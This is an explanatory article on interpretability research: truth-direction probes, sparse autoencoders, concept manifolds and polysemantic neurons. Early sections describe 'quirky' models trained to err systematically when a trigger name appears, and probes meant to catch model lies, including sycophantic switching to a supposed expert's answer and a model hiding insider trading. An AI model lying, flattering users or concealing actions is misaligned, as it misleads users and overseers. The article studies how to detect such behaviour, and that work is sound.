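Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In arithmetic, for instance, the models accept a result for "Bob" if its first digit is one too high. They fitted probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

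On Bob's hard questions, the models' own answers scored 0.59, contrast-consistent search 0.66 and the difference of means 0.72, so correct answers were partly readable from the activations even when the models gave wrong ones. However, contrast-consistent search dropped to 0.61 when it also used the unlabelled data from Bob's questions, the situation it was designed for. Probes trained on Bob's answers also did not follow the models' output on Alice's prompts, which suggests that the activations still contained Bob's answers there.

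### Two directions for truth

Labels settle which set of answers to look for, but the resulting direction may still not be invariant. Negation was an early problem. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) recount in *Truth is Universal* that Levinstein and Herrmann found that a classifier trained on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark then concluded in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that sufficiently large models represent the truth of statements linearly. In their experiments, a linear classifier trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics, but one trained only on affirmative statements still failed on negated ones.

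Bürger and colleagues explain this with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

μ + τ t_G + τ s t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both cases. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so only for affirmative statements, and is reversed for negated ones.

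If an affirmative statement changes from false to true, its activation moves by 2(t_G + t_P). For a negated statement the movement is 2(t_G − t_P). The difference of means on affirmative statements alone therefore points along t_G + t_P. On negated statements, its score changes between false and true by

(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

If t_G and t_P are equally long, the probe cannot separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, it scores the false ones higher. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, t_P cancels out, leaving only t_G. Topic cancelled out the same way when each language had texts on both sport and law.

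The general direction separated true and false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. It also worked on topics left out of training, on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on German translations. A classifier based on both directions, trained only on simple factual statements, was 94% accurate on lies that a model itself generated in more realistic situations. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families.

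A later study suggests that these pairs appear at one stage of the model's processing. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. In deeper layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share.

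Probes fitted to affirmative statements behaved as the formula predicts. They were nearly perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. In the middle layers they worked on both. Bao and colleagues had proposed in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that failures on negation depend more on the model than on the probe. The failures also depend on the layer within a single model, and high accuracy on the kind of statements a probe was fitted to does not reveal them.

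### How far truth directions transfer

Poulis and colleagues also varied the task. Some statements could be checked with a single fact about a city, while others required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Still others were equations with one, two or three operations.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth instead. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, using statements that were true by definition, in fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as descriptions of ethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one of these five types transferred well to the others. They also transferred to some existing tests of deception, such as one in which a model hides insider trading, but not equally well to all.

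Two further tests involved unusual lies. In the sycophancy test, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again on behalf of a supposed expert who had already stated an answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a sycophantic lie. In the other test, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Users would then expect false statements, so the researchers counted *true* statements as lies.

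| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations with one operation | Simple facts about cities | 0.96 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Equations with two operations | Equations with three operations | below 0.65 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | 0.57 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Alice's easy questions | Bob's hard questions | 0.72 | Mallen and Belrose |
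| Ordinary true and false statements | Sycophantic lies | about 0.55 | Ying and colleagues |
| Ordinary true and false statements | Lies with reversed expectations | about 0.55 | Ying and colleagues |
| Lies with reversed expectations | Ordinary true and false statements | about 0.28 | Ying and colleagues |

These failures do not all have the same cause. A probe trained directly on counting among five cities reached 0.82, so truth could be read from the activations there, and the two-city probe had found the wrong direction. With only two cities, the model can check each one without counting, which may explain the difference. But the activations for true and false three-operation equations were hard to separate at all, so the model may not have worked out the answer. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that harder statements were longer, which could have affected the results.

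The test with reversed expectations is difficult to interpret because the label changes meaning. A probe that tracked only literal truth should score close to 0, because the true statements count as lies in this test, while a probe that tracked whether the speaker meets expectations should score close to 1. The actual score was about 0.55, which fits neither prediction.

Sycophantic lies are the more worrying case for anyone who wants a lie detector, and the training that turns models into chat assistants seems to make them harder to detect. Ying and colleagues compared models before and after this training. Probes fitted to four of the ordinary types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models before the training, and 0.59 and 0.62 respectively after it. A truth direction tested on one version of a model may therefore generalize less well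 in the next.

The format of the prompt also affects how well probes work. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy on simple facts at certain layers. For these facts, the directions learned with and without the question were almost at right angles.

Two directions at right angles may still measure similar things. Suppose that the first entry of an activation has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of only 0.01, and that the two entries vary independently. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but their scores on actual inputs have a correlation of 0.91/1.09, or about 0.83, because the entry whose sign differs between them hardly varies. Ying and colleagues used a cosine corrected for this variance to predict how well a probe trained on one dataset would do on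 another. The corrected similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Earlier findings that truth directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles are therefore weaker evidence for separate kinds of truth than they seemed, and weaker than failed transfer.

### One general feature or several?

A model may have a single general truth feature that probes miss when their training examples are too narrow. In support of this, adding negated statements to the training examples was enough to recover a direction that also worked on new topics and in German. Similarly, but on a larger scale, Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets together, including both kinds of unusual lie, and it did about as well on each dataset as the best probe for that dataset alone.

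That result has a weakness, however, because success on all the datasets used in training doesn't show whether a direction is one general feature or a sum of narrower ones. Suppose a model stores the truth of scientific statements in one entry of its activations and the truth of statements about fiction in another. With τ again 1 for true and −1 for false, the activation is (τ, 0) for science and (0, τ) for fiction. The direction (1, 1) gives a score of τ in both cases and classifies every statement correctly, even though the model has two separate features and no general one.

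Testing a probe on a kind of statement left out of its training can help distinguish a general truth direction from a combination of separate ones. Suppose the first two entries of a model's activations hold the truth of two kinds of statement, and a third holds the truth of ethical statements. A probe trained on the first two kinds could learn the direction (1, 1, 0), which would fail on ethical statements. Ying and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new tasks, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. Such transfer is better evidence for a general direction than joint training alone, but Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may escape even a very broadly trained probe.

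On the other reading, there are several related features. Ying and colleagues first removed from the activations the directions that worked on every dataset, then those shared by only some datasets. Probes fitted to what remained were accurate on their own dataset but near chance on the others. In another experiment, they erased everything a linear probe could use to detect one type of truth. Some of the other probes still transferred to certain types but not to others, so the types appear to share directions in overlapping groups. They conclude that general, partly shared and specific directions coexist.

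Both readings are therefore partly right about what can be read from the activations, but the specific directions did better in a test of what the model uses. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured how much more probable the right answer was than a wrong one of the same type. On a logarithmic scale, the specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small and changed the model's confidence more than its answers. The comparison may also put the general direction at a disadvantage, because it was fitted partly to sycophantic lies that have little to do with factual questions. But the results are what one would expect if the probe built the general direction by adding up specific features, and the model itself used only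 those features.

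## How can shared features be found without naming them first?

The searches for French, fear of marriage and truth each began with a concept a researcher had chosen, so none could find a property nobody had thought of. Researchers train sparse autoencoders on activations without labels or logical rules, and only afterwards look at what the features respond to.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

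A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each of the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Latent i has a direction dᵢ, which is the same for every input, and a strength zᵢ, which varies with the input.

The first half of the network, the encoder, computes the strengths:

zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h(x) + bᵢ)

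Here eᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ is a constant, so each latent is a linear readout whose negative scores become zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to a fixed list c:

ĥ(x) = c + Σ zᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to minimise the average of this loss:

‖h(x) − ĥ(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the strengths and so pushes most of them to exactly zero. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. Instead of the penalty, some sparse autoencoders use a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero.

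The French sports text had the activation (2, 1) in the two-entry layer used earlier. Suppose a dictionary for this layer has four latents with directions of length 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let eᵢ = dᵢ and bᵢ = −0.05 for every latent, with c = 0 and λ = 0.1.

| Latent | Direction | Score | Strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1.95 | 1.95 | (1.95, 0) |
| Sport | (0, 1) | 0.95 | 0.95 | (0, 0.95) |
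| Law | (0, −1) | −1.05 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Recipes | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.45 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The names are for the reader and aren't used in training. The contributions add up to (1.95, 0.95), so the squared error is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. The penalty is 0.1 × 2.90 = 0.29, and the loss is 0.295. Strengths of 2 and 1 would reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the loss would be slightly higher, at 0.300, so an L1 penalty makes strengths a little too low. A top-k rule avoids this error. With k = 2 and every bᵢ at zero, it would reconstruct the activation perfectly. With k = 1, it would keep only the French latent and lose the topic.

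### Why sparsity should produce shared features

Real dictionaries are far smaller than the collections they are trained on, so a latent lowers the loss most if it is useful on many inputs. A French direction, for example, helps to reconstruct every French text, whatever the topic. A dictionary of unlimited size would not need shared directions, because it could hold one direction for every text and use only one latent at a time.

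Sparsity also makes the problem solvable. With four directions and only two entries, many combinations add up to (2, 1). For example, French at 2, sport at 6 and law at 5 would work, because sport and law mostly cancel. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains that a long list of strengths can be recovered from a short activation only because most of the strengths are zero.

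This reasoning assumes that features are directions, that they add up, and that few are active at once. Word order is a problem for the second assumption. "The actor will see the chef" and "The chef will see the actor" contain the same words, so they would have the same activation if an activation were just the sum of one direction per word. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) proposes that networks multiply a list of numbers for each word by a list for its role in the sentence. For example, "actor" could be (1, 0) and "chef" (0, 1), with (1, 0) for the subject role and (0, 1) for the object role. Multiplying every entry of a word's list by every entry of its role's list, then adding the results for the two words, gives (1, 0, 0, 1) for the first sentence and (0, 1, 1, 0) for the second.

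These are still sums, but each term now stands for a word in a role. A dictionary could hold "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as separate latents, but then neither would be active on all sentences about actors. On simple subject-verb-object sentences, Zhang and McCoy's formula accounted for over 90% of the variation in the activations of sentence-embedding models, and for over 60% in three language models. Other structure could account for the rest, which is up to 40% in the language models.

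### From 4,096 latents to millions

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic first tried to train models whose neurons would each stand for one thing, which would have made a dictionary unnecessary. They forced the models to use very few neurons at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain this with a model that has a single on-or-off neuron. Four kinds of input, A to D, are equally common, and each has its own correct next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time. Its prediction error is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two unrelated triggers, even though nothing is in superposition.

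Bricken and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoders instead. They tested these on a language model with one layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations and examined one with 4,096 latents in detail. Some latents responded to easily defined kinds of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, so they could calculate how well each of these latents matched its description. They argue that several of these latents are specific to the text described, affect the output as expected and do not correspond to any single neuron. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) developed the approach in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

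It was unclear whether a method that worked on a tiny one-layer model would also work on a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained three dictionaries. They counted a latent as dead if it was not active on any of 10 million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Remaining |
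|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

That percentage is hard to interpret by itself. If 99% of the variation lies along one direction, a dictionary that reconstructs this direction perfectly and only half of everything else still explains 99.5%. Delisle and Tan (2026) found an extreme case in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Their dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variation but left 33.0% of the variation outside the dominant direction unexplained. The dominant direction comes from a few enormous values in the activations. Removing it before training and adding it back afterwards cut the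 error on the rest by about a third.

The best-known latent from Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic, it is active on references to the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although Anthropic trained the dictionary only on activations from text. This invariance is striking because a photograph and a Greek sentence have no surface form in common. But Templeton and colleagues state that they chose the example images by hand, so we cannot tell from them what fraction of pictures of the bridge would activate the latent.

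To measure how specific the latent was, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the latent's description for about 1,000 activations. The text matched well for all the strong activations, but some weaker ones were on text about other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates the latent has nothing to do with the bridge, and that naming latents after their strongest examples "gives a false sense of security". Similarly, the Trump neuron in CLIP had high precision only at a strict threshold. Claude's ratings also covered only inputs that activated the latent, so they measured precision and not recall.

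The size of the dictionary matters too. In the dictionary with about a million latents, a latent for popular tourist attractions responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. It is reasonable to describe the bridge either as a tourist attraction or as a specific landmark, and the training loss does not depend on which level of detail people would choose.

Interventions gave further evidence. When Anthropic turned up the strength of the Golden Gate latent, Claude's answers began to focus on the bridge. As with the earlier steering results, this does not show how much the model relies on the latent in ordinary use.

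### Features shared across languages

The Golden Gate latent is a single, well-chosen example. A more systematic comparison needs the same task in several languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model finds antonyms in several languages. They identified some features for a word's meaning and others for the prompt's language.

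*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats this case study on Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary neurons. It gives each neuron two AUROCs, one for how well the neuron distinguished the languages of the prompts and one for how well it distinguished the words whose antonyms the model had to find. Neurons for the word's meaning were in the early and middle layers. Neurons for the language were spread through the whole model, with a large peak in the final layers, where one responded to Chinese output. So finding such features does not always require a dictionary. But a neuron that separates a small set of antonym prompts may respond to many other things in ordinary text, as the neurons for two-word expressions did.

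*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Like a sparse autoencoder, a cross-layer transcoder has sparse latents, but it is trained to predict what the model's layers compute from an activation rather than to reproduce the activation. The study covers English, Arabic, German, French and Chinese, and models whose training text was 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% English. It measures sharing by entropy, which is 0 for a latent active in only one language and log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, for a latent equally active in all five. Latents in the early and late layers were mostly specific to one language, and groups of latents with high entropy appeared in the middle layers, but determiners and prepositions remained largely language-specific throughout.

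Differences in grammar could explain why a model shares some features across languages and not others. In English, a verb has to agree with its subject ("she walks", "they walk"), whereas Mandarin verbs do not change. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examines agreement in 29 languages and five families of models by comparing which attention heads (parts of a model that move information between tokens) matter for the task. The models used much more similar sets of heads for pairs of languages that both visibly mark agreement than for pairs that included a language without conjugation, but the overlap was only partial. A model may therefore share a feature among languages that need the same operation without extending it to the others.

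### Concepts that lie on curves

The first assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that features are directions, fits some concepts badly. Language models arrange the days of the week roughly in a circle, with neighbouring days next to each other. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and each following day is a seventh of a turn further round. The direction (1, 0) then gives these scores:

| Day | Score |
|---|---|
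| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.8, this direction detects Monday perfectly. But it doesn't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, and no single direction gives scores that increase evenly from each day to the next all the way round the week. All mentions of days still share the circle, but describing a position on it takes two scores.

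In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such shapes in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They use "manifold" to mean a curved, low-dimensional structure on which a concept's activations appear to lie. They found manifolds for days, ages, temperatures, years and colours. Moving an activation along the path from Wednesday to Thursday changed the output token probabilities smoothly, which suggests that the model uses these manifolds.

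A dictionary can represent a manifold with a small, fixed group of latents that it uses for every point, or it can tile the manifold, with one latent for each stretch. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised decoder uses a fixed group if the reconstruction is good, the right group exists and the dictionary's directions are different enough. For a shape that lies in k dimensions, the largest cosine between any two directions has to be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle.

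Real dictionaries fell between the two. The researchers trained five types of sparse autoencoder and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variation. Reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than it has dimensions, and the latents partly duplicated one another. For the manifold of calendar years, most of the dictionaries had some latents that tracked the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, and others that tracked the decade. None represented the year as a whole.

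Anyone who reads latents one at a time could miss the concept completely. In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this research took place, describes a manifold of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The 23 latents that reconstruct it have labels such as words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation", human evolutionary history and boundaries between XML tags, but none of the labels is rhyme.

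Tiling might also leave too few latents for other features. Suppose a curved concept occurs in 10% of inputs, and one more latent would reduce the error on it by 1%, for an average saving of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. A simple feature that occurs once in 10,000 inputs can save at most 0.0001, so the extra latent goes to the curve. In one simulation in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025), a single common manifold took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features.

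Whether this happens in practice is an open question. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments, extra latents soon stopped helping the sparse autoencoders when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which may be more realistic.

If a dictionary has broken a manifold into pieces, researchers can try to reassemble it by grouping latents. Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, which comes from physics, to records of which latents were active together. The model separates how often each latent is active from whether two latents occur together more or less often than expected from their frequencies. Latents for different days of the week exclude one another, so a strong negative link can be as informative as a positive one. Comparing the directions of latents did not work, because latents on the same curve can point in quite different directions.

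The grouping recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found one nobody had labelled, for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. These results are encouraging, but the comparison of grouping methods used only three latents for each of three concepts. Bhalla and colleagues also consider the approach a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

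Other methods look for the curve directly. Goodfire trained a small network to predict images of a car on a hill, and found that its activations for the car's position formed a curve. Moving an activation along the curve moved the car smoothly, but moving it in a straight line garbled the image or made the car jump to another place. Straight lines are risky on the circle of days for a similar reason. The point halfway along a straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre, while every real day is at a distance of 1, so the model has probably never had to process anything like it. Goodfire still considers sparse autoencoders valuable for breaking models down at scale.

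### When one adjective changes many latents

If an activation is a sum of features, adding a compatible property to an input, such as changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel", should add latents and leave the existing ones active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They built 200 sequences, each starting with a sentence such as "This is a shovel." and then adding up to five adjectives before the noun, and recorded which latents were active on the noun.

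Typically, between 20% and 60% of the noun's original latents stopped being active after the change. The fraction rose with the number of adjectives and was often higher in deeper layers. The main results come from a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, but the trends were broadly the same in models with up to 27 billion.

Part of this could be an artefact of the method. A top-k dictionary always has the same number of active latents, so every new one has to displace an old one. This means top-k dictionaries cannot pass the test, though other types can in principle. When Bolik and colleagues built artificial activations by adding known directions together, sufficiently large dictionaries kept nearly all of the expected latents.

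In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used them. Of these, around 80% had scores close to zero on the noun, which suggests they had faded rather than been actively suppressed. Dictionaries designed to reduce feature absorption, in which more specific latents replace general ones, lost latents at similar rates. This suggests that absorption was not the main cause of the loss.

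These findings do not rule out a latent that reliably responds to shovels. The test counts every active latent equally, so one latent could stay active on every shovel, yellow or not, while half of the others changed. The results are a bigger problem for anyone who measures how similar two inputs are by counting the latents they share. Bolik and colleagues tried this on categories from psychology experiments, in which people rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. Overlap between sets of latents had almost no correlation with the human ratings, and it recovered the boundaries between categories no better than the original activations did. The experiments changed inputs only by adding adjectives, so paraphrases could behave differently.

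### Features of the activations or features of the model?

A sparse autoencoder can do its training task perfectly and still find the wrong features. It is trained only to describe each activation with a small number of features, and the features that do this best may not be the ones the rest of the model uses.

Two dictionaries for the two-entry layer illustrate this. One has separate latents for French, sport and law. The other has four latents, one for each combination of language and topic. Both can reconstruct all four texts exactly, so training favors the one with the lower L1 penalty. The table gives the sum of the strengths for each text.

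| Text | Activation | Separate latents | Combined latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, sport | (2, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| French, law | (2, −1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| English, sport | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| English, law | (0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 8 | about 6.47 |

The combined latents have the lower penalty because one diagonal step is shorter than two steps at right angles. A top-k rule with k = 1 would also favour them. But no latent in the resulting dictionary is active on both French texts, so the search does not find the feature that the texts share.

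Suppose a later layer sets the output language using only the first entry of the activation. The model then uses a general French feature, and the combined latents hide it. If the later layer instead treated French sport as a special case, the combined latents would be the better description. The activations are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only them can determine which description is right.

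The opposite mistake is also possible, where a dictionary includes a latent for a real regularity in the data that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network receives people's heights and weights, and uses only the height to choose a trouser length and only the weight to choose a dose of medicine. Tall people tend to be heavier, so a dictionary might well include a latent for "large person".

How serious the problem is depends partly on the size of the dictionary. Covering 20 languages and 1,000 topics would take 1,020 entries with separate latents and 20,000 with combined ones. A small dictionary has no room for the combinations, so it has to learn the general features, but this constraint weakens as dictionaries grow. Combined latents can still be used to detect a language. Adding the strengths of "French sport" and "French law" gives a score that is high on both French texts. But a researcher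 who adds them has already thought of looking for French, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

Bricken and colleagues anticipated some of these concerns. They left open whether models are composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description. They also deliberately chose a fairly weak encoder, since a more powerful method might extract features from the activations that the model could not use. Because training does not take into account a latent's effect on the output, that effect can serve as an independent check. If turning up "French sport" changed the language but turning up "large person" changed nothing, this would be evidence that the model uses the first but not the second. Such a test can expose a latent that does nothing, but it is much worse at distinguishing a combined latent from the general feature inside it, because adding the direction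 for French sport also moves the activation towards French.

A more direct response is to include the model's computation in the search. For instance, a transcoder's latents must help predict a layer's output from its input. This helps when the layer ignores part of its input, but not when it only rotates its input, because the combined latents would predict the rotated output just as well. Methods that cover several layers at once, or that also reward simple connections between latents, use more information, but they can still favour a combination because it is sparser.

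Researchers have also begun to decompose a network's weights instead of its activations, looking for a way to split them into parts so that only a few parts matter for any one input. The weights contain the entire computation, and a correlation in the data, such as between people's height and weight, does not by itself create a part of the network that uses it. The drawback is size, since a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights but produces only 1,000 values. Researchers also can't tell from a set of weights alone that it deals with French. They still have to collect the inputs on which it matters and work out what those inputs have in common.

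## Do the inputs that activate one neuron have a single property in common?

Researchers began training dictionaries because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google released in 2014. Neuron 55 in its layer 4e (4e:55) responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. If those pictures have something in common, the neuron may respond to a single property that nobody had described.

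### The cat-and-car neuron

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) held that most mysterious neurons have a simple explanation, but made an exception for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One example was neuron 4e:55. The evidence came from feature visualisation, in which a computer adjusts an image step by step to maximise a neuron's value. The images for 4e:55 showed the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The paper concluded that the neuron responded to each of these things rather than to a subtle property they shared.

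*What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on LessWrong, describes how to test whether the cats and cars that activate a neuron share a property. If the neuron represented sleekness, snakes and ferrets should activate it too. According to the explainer, experiments of this kind on similar neurons found that only cats and cars activated them. However, such a result depends on which images the researchers looked at and which properties they thought of.

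Nick Cammarata, one of the paper's authors, changed his mind on 15 October 2026. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that he and others misread this evidence. He now works at Goodfire, which produced much of the research on manifolds. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes his account of looking again at a grid of cat and car images that he had seen hundreds of times. After wondering for a few seconds what one thing they might show, he decided it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car has a similar outline when seen at an angle.

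Press reports list more inputs that fit this description. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate the neuron, while rounded shapes push its value the other way. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* says that a Dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't activate it.

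The flames and the pool table are the most informative of these because they are neither animals nor vehicles. They are evidence that the neuron doesn't respond only to cats and cars, but they don't rule out that it responds to something besides the shape. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature underlying both.

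An invented neuron shows how both descriptions could be partly right. Let v be 1 if the image contains a V shape, f be 1 if it contains fur and whiskers, and s be 1 if it contains shiny metal. Suppose the neuron's value is

max(0, 2v + f + s − 1.5)

The neuron's activation is 0.5 on a V-shaped flame, 1.5 on a cat's face or a car front that forms a V, and 0 on a curled-up cat with no V in view. Of these images, only those with a V activate the neuron, but how strongly they do so also varies with the object. Someone who looks at the images that activate it most will call it a cat-and-car neuron, and someone who tries simple shapes will call it a V neuron. To separate the two descriptions, a researcher has to vary shape and object independently, as with language and topic in the French example, and compare how strongly the neuron activates as well as whether it does.

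### Triggers that are related step by step

Cammarata thinks that when a neuron's inputs don't share a property as simple as a V shape, the apparent polysemanticity mostly comes from what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron adds new triggers that are close to its existing ones. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

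Each step in this chain makes sense, since "diy" contains "iy" and "do it yourself" means the same as "diy". But the two ends need not have anything in common. "Riyadh" contains "iy" and has nothing to do with home repairs. If a neuron responded to "Riyadh", "diy" and "do it yourself", these inputs would share no single property apart from activating it. Recursive generalization and the V shape therefore differ in what they imply a neuron's inputs have in common. Recursive generalization would explain how the neuron came to have its triggers, but the neuron would still not be an invariant feature for "iy" or for home repairs.

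Under superposition, by contrast, features would share a neuron only because they rarely occur together. Many other groupings would have worked almost as well, so knowing one input that activates the neuron tells us little about the others. Under recursive generalization, these inputs are similar in some sense, so knowing one should help a researcher guess others.

The two explanations also make different predictions about smaller networks. Superposition predicts that a network that runs out of neurons will combine unrelated things in one neuron. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that small networks instead had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. He attributes the confusing neurons in the original network's last layer to problems with its architecture. After he made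 improvements that are now standard, without changing the model's size or training data, he judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, up from almost none.

Cammarata also reconsiders a circuit (a group of connected neurons) that *Zoom In* used to introduce the idea of superposition. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and he and Olah had assumed that later neurons would recover it from the combination. He now says that no later neuron does so, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

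These arguments are about InceptionV1 and do not refute superposition in general. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that stored five features in two dimensions. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) also gives competing evidence from InceptionV1 itself. It applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers, where they split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features and found curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons. Early layers may use combinations of neurons more than later layers do, or the autoencoders may have divided neurons that the network uses as single units. As with the combined latents for language and topic, the cleaner description of the activations is not necessarily the one the network uses.

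Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives examples, and Bricken and colleagues' single neuron with two triggers was another. If Cammarata is right about 4e:55, a famous example of superposition is no longer evidence for it, but so far this is one neuron out of many.

### How many neurons have one main job?

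From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

A pole is the positive or the negative end of a neuron's values. Many current language models have neurons that multiply two scores:

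n(x) = g(u · h(x)) × (v · h(x))

Here u and v are lists of weights, and g is a function that turns strongly negative scores into values near zero. The first factor acts as a gate, and the second can be positive or negative, so the neuron's value can be too. The value might be strongly positive on one kind of text and strongly negative on another, and the audit would count these as two poles, each with inputs that have a single property in common. If 90% of poles met that standard, and a neuron's two poles were independent, both poles would meet it in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons. Even in those neurons, the property could differ between the two poles.

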